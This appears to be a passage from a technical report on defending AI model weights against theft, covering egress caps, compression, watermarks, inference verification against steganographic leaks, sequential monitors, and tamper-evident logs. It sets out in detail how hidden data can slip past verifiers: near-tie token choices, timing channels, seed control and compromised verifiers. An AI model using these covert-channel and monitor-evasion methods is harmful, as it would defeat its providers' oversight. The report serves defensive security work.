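The paper's generous guess is that an attacker could control 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of a service's 100 million daily users, without standing out. The three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 used about 24,000 accounts in total. With that many, stealing the compressed weights through text alone would take over eight years and succeed about 4% of the time. But if each account received ten times as much text as an average one, as a busy programming agent might, the theft would take about ten months.

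Better detection helps most against slow thefts. If the provider's daily chance of detection rose from 0.1% to 1%, the attacker's chance of finishing undetected would fall from 69% to 2% over 375 days, but would still be 93% over 7.4 days. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model keeps this daily chance, p, fixed however active the attacker is. An attacker who doubles the number of accounts to finish sooner probably becomes easier to notice, so the fastest thefts in the table are probably riskier for the attacker than they appear.

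### How far weights can shrink

Companies already compress models, often to a half or a quarter of their original size, to run them more cheaply. Their customers need the compressed model to work immediately, but a thief can make the file much smaller if it only has to work after further training. Brown and colleagues report that 16-fold to 100-fold compression may be possible with little loss, though their evidence is much better for 16-fold than for 100-fold.

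The paper reports tests on two small open models from the Qwen2 family. The one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 56.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%. After it was compressed from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 and then restored, it scored 54.9%. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. At 0.58 bits per parameter, or about 28-fold compression, the score fell to 48.4%.

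The 7-billion-parameter model lost much more, with its score dropping from 70.5% to 48.5% at roughly 11-fold compression. It got only a twentieth as much training to recover, so the result doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. Still, a drop this large doesn't support a claim of minimal loss.

The figure of 100-fold and above is extrapolated from a third model, Llama-3-70B. The researchers measured how closely its compressed weights matched the originals and found small errors even at 0.1 bits per parameter, which is 160-fold compression. They did not run full tests of how well the compressed model worked. Larger models generally had smaller errors, so a frontier model might compress better than those they tested, but they tested no model with a trillion parameters.

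Even 16-fold compression would force a provider to set a much lower cap. Suppose the provider wants the theft of a 3.6-terabyte model to take a year if the thief uses the whole allowance. Without compression, the cap can be 0.9 megabits per second, enough to send about 330,000 users ten pages of text a day each. With 16-fold compression, it has to fall to 57 kilobits per second, about the speed of a dial-up modem, which would serve about 20,000 users.

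### Defences in the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of changing the weights to make theft harder or easier to trace.

One approach was to train the model so that its weights compress less well. This increased the compressed size by 3% to 10%. By the formula, a theft that would have taken 375 days would take at most 38 days longer.

Another method was to keep changing the weights in ways that leave the model's answers the same, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found that an attacker could undo the changes for a single layer with little effort. Recovering a whole model this way seemed much harder, so the method might still delay a thief, but they did not show that it would stop one.

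A forensic watermark hides a signature in the weights that records where and when the developer made that copy. If a stolen copy turned up later, its owner could trace it to a data centre or server, fix the weakness there and take the thief to court. In one experiment, adding a 128-bit signature to one layer took a tenth of a second, and all 128 bits were still readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens.

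The watermark does not prevent theft, and the owner can read it only by inspecting the stolen weights. It may therefore expose a thief who publishes or sells the model, but not a government that runs it in secret. The researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. Their test also differed from the theft described in the rest of the paper, in which the thief compresses the weights heavily and then trains them on up to a billion tokens, about 800 times as many as in the watermark test. Developers can still justify the watermark because it is cheap and gives each copy its own signature, which makes an insider's leak easier to trace.

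### When answers are no longer small

Each user receives very little text compared with the size of the weights, but the total across a large service adds up quickly. In the example above, 100 million users receive 24 trillion bits a day, so the service sends out as much data as the weights contain every 1.2 days. A cap high enough for this traffic does not by itself make theft slow. The estimate of 6,000 days also assumes that the attacker controls only one user in 500 and can hide data in only one bit out of ten. Identity checks have to keep the attacker's share of users small, and checks for hidden data have to keep the share of usable bits small.

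A provider can divide the traffic among many sites and cap each one separately. An intruder at one of 100 equal sites could then use only a hundredth of the total data allowance. But the provider would also have 100 sites to defend, and an intruder who got into several could take a different part of the weight file from each.

Video and audio output is harder to cap, as the table shows. Brown and colleagues suggest running the language model on separate servers from the systems that turn its output into speech or pictures. The language model's servers would then send out only text, so their cap could stay low. This works when separate models produce the media. If a single valuable model generates video directly, its servers have to send out video and need a higher cap.

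Providers can also compress the answers. Greenblatt proposes running the same weaker model on both sides of the boundary to predict the next token, so that the inference server needs to send only the information the weaker model could not predict. In an experiment by his colleague Fabien Roger on small models, text compressed to less than one bit per token. At one bit per token, the service with 100 million users would take about 43 days to send as many bits as the uncompressed weights contain.

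Greenblatt tested his argument on a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights. If the model wrote a short book for every person on Earth, it would produce 800 trillion tokens. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books would be 10 terabytes, a tenth the size of the weights. At one bit per token, which Roger's experiment roughly supports, they would be as large as the weights. Roger's results suggested that reaching 0.1 bits would need further measures, such as training the strong model to write text that the weaker one can predict.

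The size premise also depends on a commercial choice. Greenblatt had argued that a developer's best model would not produce vastly more tokens than it has parameters, because a company with that much demand would do better to train a larger model. He later found capping outgoing data somewhat less compelling, because developers, OpenAI in particular, had begun favouring smaller models that do more computing per answer. But users don't usually receive the model's reasoning, so much of the extra computing adds nothing to outgoing traffic. Hiding the reasoning therefore helps against weight theft as well as distillation.

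### Moving the weights on purpose

A cap of 10 gigabytes a day slows an engineer delivering a new model to another data centre as much as it slows a thief, because both need to send terabytes. The developer therefore has to create an exception for approved deliveries, and an attacker will then try to make the theft look like one. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work it still had to do.

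In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues confine each Weight Enclave to one building, forbid direct network connections between enclaves, and require staff to carry any larger transfer on encrypted drives instead of sending it over the network. The draft acknowledges that this could rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data throughout training. It mentions exchanging updates once a day by drive as a speculative alternative. A company that serves customers from many sites would also have to deliver every new model to them on drives.

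Partners' data centres are the other exception. In February 2026, Anthropic offered its main models through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure as well as directly. When a partner's machines hold the weights, the developer's cap is only as reliable as the partner's network and staff. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent security. Its list of examples, which isn't meant to be complete, includes access approval, audit logs and protection against insiders, but not an egress cap.

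### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

In late 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude, a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was probably violating its ASL-3 security standard, under which it promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a commercial interest in rival models and control the buildings where Claude runs. The critic argued that a team at one of these companies, with a senior executive's backing, could get unlimited physical access to the machines and extract the decrypted weights. The critic thought such a theft was unlikely but held that Anthropic had promised protection against it under the standard as written.

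Anthropic denied the violation. It said that it extends ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment, without exceptions for partners, and that the scenario was outside the standard, because sophisticated insiders are excluded. One of its staff added that, in his understanding, the company was highly protected even against partners' employees who can reach the machines but are not authorised to access the weights. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in that design. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have often defeated such protections.

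Much of the disagreement is about the word "insider". The standard's list of attackers refers to "internal employees", which suggests people who work for Anthropic. But its definition of a sophisticated insider depends on access to systems that process the weights, which could include the manager of a partner's data centre. If partners' managers count as insiders, Anthropic did not break its promise, but it promised less than many readers thought. If they don't, Anthropic kept its promise only if the partners' hardware and procedures would withstand an attack by their own executives, and it has not published the evidence an outsider would need to judge that.

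In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic again claimed protection against corporate espionage and again defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process the weights, but still did not say whether a partner's employees count. It also said the specific lists of required controls in its earlier policy had proved "overly rigid" and that it now used the levels mainly as descriptions. In October, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its goals because it was building more of its own. Copies that run in its own buildings would no longer depend on a partner's executives, but those on the partners' cloud platforms still would.

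## Checking that answers carry no hidden data

An egress cap must let customers' answers through, and an intruder who controls an inference server decides what those answers contain. Suppose an accomplice opens an ordinary account and asks for a summary of a novel. The compromised server writes a readable summary whose wording also encodes a few bits of the weights file, and the accomplice's software turns the words back into bits. This is steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another that looks innocent.

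An answer that carries hidden data can look like a sensible reply to a harmless question from a paying account, so the gateway can't detect the data from the answer's appearance. Text generally compresses better than weights, according to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), so compressing the answers, as described earlier, allows a tighter cap, though the cap can never be zero.

### Why filters on the text are weak

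A pattern filter searches answers for signs of smuggled data, such as long strings of random characters. It catches carelessly hidden data but misses data hidden in a well-written summary, which shows no such signs.

A perplexity filter measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. If the model gave a token a probability of p, the token's surprisal is −log₂ p bits, so a token with a one in eight chance has a surprisal of 3 bits. Perplexity rises with the average surprisal per token. Each token from a vocabulary of 200,000 could in theory carry more than 17 bits of hidden data, but an answer written that way would be gibberish, and the filter would block it.

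An intruder on the inference server can evade the filter because the server calculates the same probabilities that the filter relies on. Most sentences can continue in several natural ways, and the choice among them can carry data without making the text look odd. In their 2025 paper on inference verification, Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem that, if ordinary cryptography works, there is a way to hide data that no practical filter can reliably detect from the text alone. The theorem's hiding method may need too much computing to be practical, so the theorem shows a limit on filters rather than a ready-made attack.

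Perplexity filters also block honest customers' requests. A list of random numbers or test passwords should be hard to predict, so a filter strict enough to slow a patient thief will block many requests for them.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

Inference verification compares an answer with the one that an honest server would have given. Rinberg and colleagues propose three steps:

1. The gateway logs each prompt and answer, together with the model version, the code version and the seed, a number that fixes the random choices made while writing the answer.
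2. A separate verification server picks a secret random sample of the log and recomputes those answers with a trusted copy of the model.
3. The verification server flags tokens that an honest server would have been very unlikely to produce, and the security team investigates.

The seed makes this possible. After the model has scored every token in its vocabulary, a separate program called a sampler chooses one. In one common method, Gumbel-Max sampling, the sampler generates a random number for each token, adds it to the token's score and picks the highest total:

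chosen token = the token with the largest (score + T × noise)

T is the temperature, the randomness setting described earlier. A program generates the random-looking noise from the seed, so anyone with the same seed can reproduce it. Here is an invented example with T = 1.

| Candidate | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 5.0 | −0.2 | 4.8 |
| stream | 4.6 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
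| brook | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

An honest server with this seed writes "stream". If a compromised server writes "river" instead, a perplexity filter will not flag it, because the model gave "river" the highest score. The verification server can detect the substitution, because "river" scores 0.3 below "stream" once the seed is applied.

The same reasoning applies to requests for random numbers. One of the researchers gave the model Llama 3.3 70B a list of 99 random numbers and asked for one more, with the temperature set to zero. In ten attempts, it produced only two different numbers. If a thief replaced the expected number with a piece of the weights, the number sent would almost certainly differ from the expected one.

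The verification server feeds the model the prompt and the logged answer together, and calculates in one pass what the sampler should have chosen at each position. If it generated the answer again from the beginning, one differing token would change the context for every later token, and the two texts would diverge. Processing existing text in one pass is called prefill. *DiFR*, a companion paper by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), puts the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of generating an answer token by token.

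Other ways of checking a server's work are slower or leave the sampler unchecked. A cryptographic proof could show that the server did the calculation correctly, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a 500-token answer would take about 15 days. A server can also send fingerprints of the model's internal signals with each answer. These show that the model processed the text, but not that the sampler chose it, so an intruder could write any text, run it through the model and send matching fingerprints.

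### Why honest servers disagree

A difference between two servers' answers doesn't prove tampering, because computers round numbers and honest servers don't always produce identical answers. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits calculates 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two fours first, 1,000 + 8 becomes 1,010. AI chips add up huge numbers of values, and the order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling at that moment.

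These errors are tiny, so they usually change the chosen token only when the two highest totals are nearly equal. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when the server and the verifier used the same seed. Where tokens differed, usually only two or three were plausible. Rinberg and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times. At about 95% of the points in the resulting texts, all the answers that had matched up to then continued with the same token.

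A provider can remove most of this noise by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. This works only if the server and the verifier have the same hardware and software, and Rinberg and colleagues estimate that it adds about 60% overhead to inference. The provider would still need the log, the seed and the verification server, but any mismatch would then be grounds for an investigation.

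Otherwise, the provider has to measure how much honest servers disagree. It runs normal prompts on trusted machines and records the mismatches, which the verifier uses as a baseline to spot more or larger ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that mixing two types of Nvidia chip, the A100 and the H200, widened the range of honest results for one model so much that a small change in temperature became hard to detect. Where possible, providers should therefore verify answers on the type of chip that produced them.

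Verification also catches ordinary faults, which can justify the expense of running it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found it, sometimes putting Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. The bug had stopped the sampler from choosing the most likely tokens, the kind of error that recomputing with the seed reveals.

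### The security game

Rinberg and colleagues model the contest between thief and verifier as a game to prove a limit on what any thief could achieve. A referee draws a secret string of n random bits, which stands for a piece of the weights. The intruder on the inference server sees the string and writes an answer. A warden, which represents the verification server, examines the answer using the seed. If the warden flags the answer, the thief loses. Otherwise the accomplice outside reads it, and the thief wins if the accomplice reconstructs all n bits. The intruder and the accomplice may agree on any code in advance, and in the version that is harder for the defender, the accomplice also knows the seed.

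The warden bases its decision on the fixed-seed sampling likelihood, which is the probability that an honest server, given the same prompt and seed, would have produced that token, allowing for rounding errors. In the earlier example, "stream" has a likelihood close to 100% and "river" close to zero, because rounding errors are usually much smaller than 0.3. If the two totals had been 5.100 and 5.099, both words would have had a substantial likelihood.

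The warden sets a threshold, τ, for the average surprise per token that it will accept, with surprise now measured against the honest server's behaviour for that seed. For an answer of ℓ tokens, the thief's chance of winning is then at most:

2^(ℓτ − n)

The warden accepts an answer only if an honest server would give it with probability at least 2^(−ℓτ). These probabilities can't add up to more than one, so there are at most 2^(ℓτ) such answers. The thief can therefore send at most 2^(ℓτ) different messages, or ℓτ bits, without being flagged.

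With a threshold of 0.08 bits per token, the thief can hide at most 80 bits in an answer of 1,000 tokens. An attempt to send 90 bits would succeed at most once in about 1,000 tries, however the thief encodes them. Stealing one terabyte of weights would take at least 100 billion such answers.

The theorem also gives a formula for the share of honest answers that the warden wrongly flags, but at any useful threshold the result is above 100%. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be measured in experiments.

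A tighter limit applies if the accomplice can't learn the seed. In the researchers' tests, ordinary rounding differences allowed more than one token at only about 2% of positions, and usually just two. A choice between two tokens carries one bit, so the thief would get little more than 0.02 bits per token, or 20 bits in the 1,000-token answer. This limit also holds only if each random draw depends on the tokens already written and the intruder has limited time to search for a convenient answer. The researchers acknowledge that a thief might find prompts that produce many more near-ties than normal conversation does.

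### What the tests measured

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models, two Llama and two Qwen, with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. They generated answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations.

The researchers estimated how much data a thief could hide, without running an actual theft. At each position, they counted the different tokens the verifier would have accepted and assumed that the thief could make full use of the choice, so the result does not depend on any particular hiding method. A position with eight acceptable tokens could carry three bits of hidden data, while a position with only one could carry none.

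On the largest model, Qwen3-30B, the verifier reduced the data a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, slowing theft more than 200-fold. The maximum is roughly 16 bits per token, so the thief could hide about 0.08 bits per token. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens made the results slightly worse.

The 200-fold figure assumes that the thief starts at 16 bits per token, which is generous because text carrying that much hidden data would be gibberish. Brown and colleagues assumed that a thief could use up to a tenth of the bits in ordinary text. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, that comes to 3.6 bits per token. Verification would slow this thief about 45-fold, so the text-only theft in the earlier example, which took 375 days after compression, would take about 46 years.

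The paper's false-positive rate needs similar care. The abstract puts it below 0.01%, while the discussion calls it only "minimal". The results classify a token as safe if its likelihood is above the threshold. Below the threshold, a token is suspicious if the model ranked it highly and dangerous if it didn't. Only honest tokens labelled dangerous count as false positives. The main results allow up to another 0.5% of tokens to be suspicious.

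Both rates are per token. If errors were independent, a 0.01% rate would mean that about 5% of honest 500-token answers had at least one token wrongly classed as dangerous, and a 0.5% rate would mean that about 92% had at least one wrongly classed as suspicious. A security team could not investigate every flagged answer at these rates, so it would have to combine evidence from many answers. Rinberg and colleagues leave the choice of method to the provider.

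### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

How long a theft takes depends on how much the thief dares to alter. The table below assumes a service that sends out 1 terabyte of text a day, a model whose uncompressed weights also take up 1 terabyte, and an accomplice who receives every altered answer.

| What the thief alters | Most data stolen per day | Time for full weights | Time after 16-fold compression | What random checks find |
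|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer, without restraint | 1 terabyte | 1 day | 1.5 hours | The first answer checked gives it away |
| 1% of answers, without restraint | 10 gigabytes | 100 days | 6.25 days | 460 checks have a 99% chance of including an altered answer |
| Every answer, within honest variation | 5 gigabytes | 200 days | 12.5 days | No single answer stands out |

Verification is most effective against the intermediate theft. The thief alters only 1% of answers, but the number of checks needed depends on that share, not on the size of the service. At 2 kilobytes per answer, this service would send about 500 million answers a day, so 460 checks would cover about one in a million of them. Even if the provider wanted to find 100 altered answers before acting, it would need to check only about 12,460. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one verification chip for every 200,000 inference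 chips would be enough.

The fast theft is easy to detect but might finish before anyone looks. A verification server that processes the previous day's log would discover the theft of compressed weights many hours too late. The provider therefore needs either continuous checks with an automatic shutdown, or an egress cap so low that even an unrestrained theft would take weeks. The provider could also hold back answers until the verifier has approved them, but customers would have to wait.

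The 0.5% limit describes the slow theft, where compression matters most. If the 200 days assume uncompressed weights, the 16-fold compression that Brown and colleagues reported for a small model would cut the time to 12.5 days. A provider that relied on the 200-day figure might think it had more than six months to find an intruder when it had less than two weeks.

The 12.5-day figure also holds only if the accomplice receives everything the service sends. Brown and colleagues considered it possible to receive 0.2% of the traffic, and with that share the same theft would take about 17 years. The slow theft is therefore practical only if the thief can collect a large share of all answers, which identity checks and linked account limits make harder.

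When the verifier raises an alarm, the provider should suspect the server first, because the client may have nothing to do with the intrusion. The provider can take the machine out of service and regenerate its answers elsewhere with little disruption to customers. A false alarm here mostly wastes the security team's time, whereas one from an abuse classifier can cut off an honest user. The provider should slow down or investigate a client only if altered answers keep going to the same account.

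### Adding up evidence over many answers

A thief who leaks data slowly leaves too little evidence in any one answer, so the verifier has to add up the evidence across answers. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run on 250 honest answers, would raise at least one false alarm about 92% of the time.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses this with an e-process, a running measure of evidence that stays valid whenever someone checks it. The measure behaves like the money of a gambler who bets that the server is dishonest, at odds that are fair or worse if the server is honest. The gambler starts with $1 and never adds money. By a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, the gambler's chance of ever reaching $200 against an honest server is at most 1 in 200.

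After each answer, the monitor multiplies its evidence by:

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a certain kind of mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor uses trusted traffic to set q, a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch. It sets λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the answer. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, an answer with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. An honest server that produces mismatches in 10% of answers leaves the evidence unchanged on average, since 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. A server that produces them more often raises the evidence on average.

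Between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model, so counting answers with mismatches would be a weak test for hidden data. The monitor therefore measures how close the two leading tokens were, because rounding errors often reverse a near-tie but rarely overcome a wide gap. The method tracks seven minimum gaps at once and averages the evidence, so nobody has to guess which gap a thief will choose.

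In the tests, the monitor raised an alarm when its evidence reached 200. The chance of an honest server ever triggering it was at most 1%, half of which allowed for error in estimating q. This guarantee holds only if the server was clean during calibration and the prompts, model, hardware and software have stayed the same since, so a provider has to recalibrate after changing any of them. A hostile client could also send unusual prompts to cause false alarms, perhaps until the security team stopped taking alarms seriously.

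### Which leaks the monitor caught

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues ran simulated attacks on four open models. In the easier case for the defender, the compromised part of the server couldn't see the seed, so the thief didn't know which token the verifier expected, and some mismatches occurred where the gap was wide. The monitor caught this attack in every test stream of answers, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms on streams without an attack.

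A thief who knows the seed can limit deviations to near-ties, where an honest server might also have differed. The researchers tested this at three rates for each model. The table gives the hidden bits per token and the share of streams the monitor caught within 250 answers.

| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 bits: 0% | 0.018 bits: 46% | 0.036 bits: 100% |
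| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 bits: 6% | 0.026 bits: 100% | 0.047 bits: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 bits: 0% | 0.024 bits: 0% | 0.046 bits: 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 bits: 0% | 0.017 bits: 0% | 0.030 bits: 0% |

The last two models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some parts of the model. A rounding error may send a token to a different part and change the scores much more than usual. Honest servers would then disagree more, which would make a thief's hidden data harder to detect. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation, because the four models differ in other ways. They drew all 1,000 streams for each test from the same 250 answers, so a result of 100% is weaker evidence than it would be from 1,000 independent trials.

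More calibration data would probably help. The researchers used only 125 honest answers to estimate the mismatch rates for each model. With so few answers, even if a certain mismatch never appeared, their method had to assume that up to 5.6% of honest answers might contain it. With 12,500 answers, which a commercial provider could collect in minutes, that limit would fall to about 0.06%, and the monitor could react to much rarer deviations. But more data wouldn't help catch a thief whose mismatches are no more frequent than honest ones at every gap the monitor tracks.

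The researchers also tested the earlier three-group method with a simple rule that raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. The rule raised false alarms on at least 98% of honest streams and missed every attack by the thief who couldn't see the seed. False alarms were likely because a stream of 250 answers contained at least 50,000 tokens, and at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, about five honest tokens would be labelled dangerous. It missed the attacks because the thief always chose tokens that the model ranked highly, which the method labelled suspicious at most.

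On Qwen3-30B, this undetected attack leaked an estimated 0.12 bits per token, more than the 0.08 bits that the 0.5% limit should have allowed. The limit evidently holds only if the provider also acts when suspicious tokens become more common. Rinberg and colleagues never recommended ignoring these tokens, but a provider that used only the simplest alarm would get much less protection than the headline figure suggests. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote all three verification papers discussed here, so an independent team still needs to test the method.

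### Small secrets

A leak of 0.03 bits per token is too slow to steal a large model's weights unless the thief can collect a large share of a service's answers, but it is fast enough to steal a small secret. A 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500 tokens, or roughly 30 answers of the average length in the Qwen3-30B test. The monitor did not catch a leak at this rate in 250 answers.

A decryption key can be as useful to a thief as the weights if the thief has already copied an encrypted backup, perhaps through a storage system that the verification server doesn't monitor. Providers should therefore keep backup keys off the inference servers, preferably in separate hardware that never outputs them.

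To decode the hidden data in the simulated attacks, the accomplice needed both the text and the probabilities of the leading tokens from the API. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that Anthropic's main API has no field for these probabilities, that OpenAI doesn't list them as a feature of GPT-5.6, and that Google is phasing them out for Gemini 3. Withholding them would defeat these attacks and also protects against model extraction, but a thief could still use a slower code that needs only the text.

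### What the check takes for granted

The proof assumes that a thief can send data only through the words of the answer. A thief could also encode data in the length of an answer or the delay before each fragment. If the delays carried one bit per token, they would leak about 12 times as much as the words could under the 0.08-bit limit, and recomputing the text would not detect the leak. The gateway can close most of this channel by collecting fragments and releasing them in fixed-size blocks at a steady pace. This slows the service for everyone, which may be why RAND asks for constant inference time only at its highest security level. The gateway should also refuse to send any message that doesn't answer a logged request.

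The check depends on an uncompromised verification server, but that server holds a copy of the weights and may run some of the same software as the compromised machine. An intruder might use a shared flaw to get into both. The provider can reduce this risk by giving the verifier simpler code, a separate team of administrators and almost no network connection. The verifier doesn't have to be fast, and it needs to send out only a verdict on each answer. An intruder who controlled it and hid one bit in each of 12,460 verdicts a day would get out only about 1.6 kilobytes daily, so the greater danger is that a compromised verifier would approve every answer.

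The log has to record each answer as it was sent. If the inference server writes its own log, an intruder can send an altered answer to an accomplice and log the unaltered one. The gateway should therefore write the log from the outgoing traffic, and the log must resist later changes and deletions.

The sample has to stay secret until the answers have been sent. If the verifier checked one answer in 10,000, a thief who knew which ones could hide data in the other 99.99% without being detected. A fixed schedule, such as every ten-thousandth answer, would reveal the sample in advance. The verifier should draw its sample at random after the gateway has sent the answers, and the inference server should never learn which ones it chose.

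The seed must also be beyond the thief's control. A thief who can choose it can generate answers with different seeds until one happens to carry the right message. About 1,000 attempts could be enough to send ten bits this way, and the answer would pass the check perfectly because the server really did produce it from the logged seed. Some APIs let clients set the seed so that they can repeat an experiment. A provider can keep this feature by having a separate trusted system combine the client's number with a secret key, which makes the results repeatable without letting anyone predict the noise.

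Commercial services complicate this check by using speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. This makes inference up to about 2.5 times faster. If the large model accepts only the token it would have chosen itself, the verifier can check the output much as before. Some versions also accept other likely tokens, which gives a thief more choices in which to hide data. A provider using such a version would have to recompute the small model's drafts too, or accept a higher limit on how much data a thief could smuggle out.

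## Keeping audit logs complete, confidential and hard to alter

The gateway's log is both evidence of what clients, staff and the model did and a sensitive asset. These roles conflict because investigators want a log that records a lot and that outsiders can check, which is also the most useful kind to steal.

### What an entry should contain

The table lists what an investigator is likely to need after an incident.

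| What to record | What it helps an investigator find out | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, sequence number, machine that handled the request | The order of events, and any gaps | Main log |
| Account, identifier of the credential, login method, network address | Who apparently sent the request, and what else used the same credential | Main log |
| Model version, software version, settings, seed | Whether the answer is one an honest server would have given | Main log, with the seed in a restricted store |
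| Result of each check, and the gateway's decision | Why the gateway allowed or refused the request | Restricted store |
| Prompt, attached files, tool calls, answer | What the client asked for and received | Separate encrypted store |
| Rule changes, access to the weights, searches of the log | Whether someone inside helped | A log that other staff administer |

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar record for a public agency that uses a model to help score grant proposals. The record relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints, often 32 bytes long, computed from data of any length. Anyone with the data can recompute its hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash. Each record links the hash of the proposal as it arrived, the hash of the cleaned-up text that the model read,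 a fingerprint of the model and scoring rules, the time, and the signed result. If the software dropped a page before the model read the proposal, an auditor could discover this by cleaning the original again and comparing hashes. An API gateway may also change a prompt, for example by adding a secret prefix, so it should record both what the client sent and what the model received.

The log should leave out API keys, login tokens and passwords, since anyone who read them could use them. A hash of a key is enough to match requests that used it. Copies of passports should stay with whoever verified the client's identity. If the provider keeps protected reasoning at all, it should store that reasoning separately, with stricter access. Otherwise, a distiller who can't get the reasoning through the API will try to get it from the log.

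If prompts are kept outside the main log, the log needs a link to them, such as a hash of each prompt. But a plain hash does not hide a short prompt, because a reader can hash likely prompts until one matches. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* addresses the same problem with email addresses in a public log of encryption keys. It replaces each address with the output of a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can check. A gateway can more simply add a long random number, called a salt, to each prompt before hashing it, and store the salt with the prompt.

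### Four separate properties

Suppose one day's log has a million entries. Each row of the table describes a way the log could fail on one property while keeping the other three.

| Property | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every event that should have an entry gets one | An engineer sends 300 prompts through a forgotten test port that records nothing |
| Integrity | Entries stay as written and in order, and none disappears | An administrator changes the account name in one entry |
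| Confidentiality | Only authorised people read the entries | A contractor copies the whole log but changes nothing |
| Availability | Investigators can read the log when they need it | The only decryption key is on a device that has broken |

In the first example, every cryptographic check on the million entries would succeed because nobody has altered them. Improving one property can also weaken another. For example, keeping a second copy of the log in another building improves availability but weakens confidentiality, because a thief could steal either copy.

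The term "tamper-evident" refers only to integrity. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* leaves secrecy and availability to other techniques, such as encryption and extra copies.

### Chaining the entries

In the late 1990s, the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed a log for a machine that an attacker might one day take over. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, assume that this machine can contact a trusted one only from time to time. The two machines begin by sharing a secret key, A₀. The logging machine then does the following for each entry, numbered j:

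1. It derives an encryption key from the current secret, Aⱼ, and the type of entry, and encrypts the entry.
2. It hashes the encrypted entry together with its type and the previous hash, Yⱼ₋₁. The result is Yⱼ.
3. It uses Aⱼ to compute an authentication code for Yⱼ, a short tag that nobody can produce without Aⱼ.
4. It hashes Aⱼ to get the next secret, Aⱼ₊₁, and erases Aⱼ and the encryption key.

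The second step creates a hash chain. Each hash depends on the one before it, so a change to entry 40 alters every hash from there on. An intruder could recompute those hashes but not the authentication codes, because the logging machine has erased the old secrets and nobody can reverse the hash function to recover them. Someone who breaks in after entry 1,000 therefore cannot read or rewrite the first 1,000 entries. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can derive every key and check the whole log.

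The intruder can still delete entries. Schneier and Kelsey make deletions detectable by having the trusted machine acknowledge the log when it starts and by ending each log with a closing entry. An intruder who cuts off the last hundred entries can't forge a closing entry at the new end, because the secret for that position no longer exists. Only a physical record that nobody can rewrite, such as a paper printout, can prevent deletion.

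No method of this kind protects entries written after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. Schneier and Kelsey also say their scheme is unnecessary if the machine has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted one, since it can send each entry there immediately. A gateway normally has such a connection, so it should send entries that way and keep a hash chain as a local buffer for the minutes or hours when the connection fails.

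A hash chain is slow to check. To prove that an old entry belongs to a log, the operator has to supply data for every entry between it and the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach put the size of this proof at 800 megabytes for a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million, compared with about 3 kilobytes for their own structure.

### Proving one entry among a billion

Crosby and Wallach's structure is a version of the Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. For a log with four entries, it works like this:

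1. Hash each entry to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
2. Hash h₁ and h₂ together to get h₁₂, and h₃ and h₄ to get h₃₄.
3. Hash h₁₂ and h₃₄ together to get the root, which the operator signs and gives to auditors.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends the entry with h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes the entry to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂. If the result equals the root, the entry is in the log. The auditor never sees the other three entries.

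This inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and every extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A log with 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion, has 30 levels, so the proof takes:

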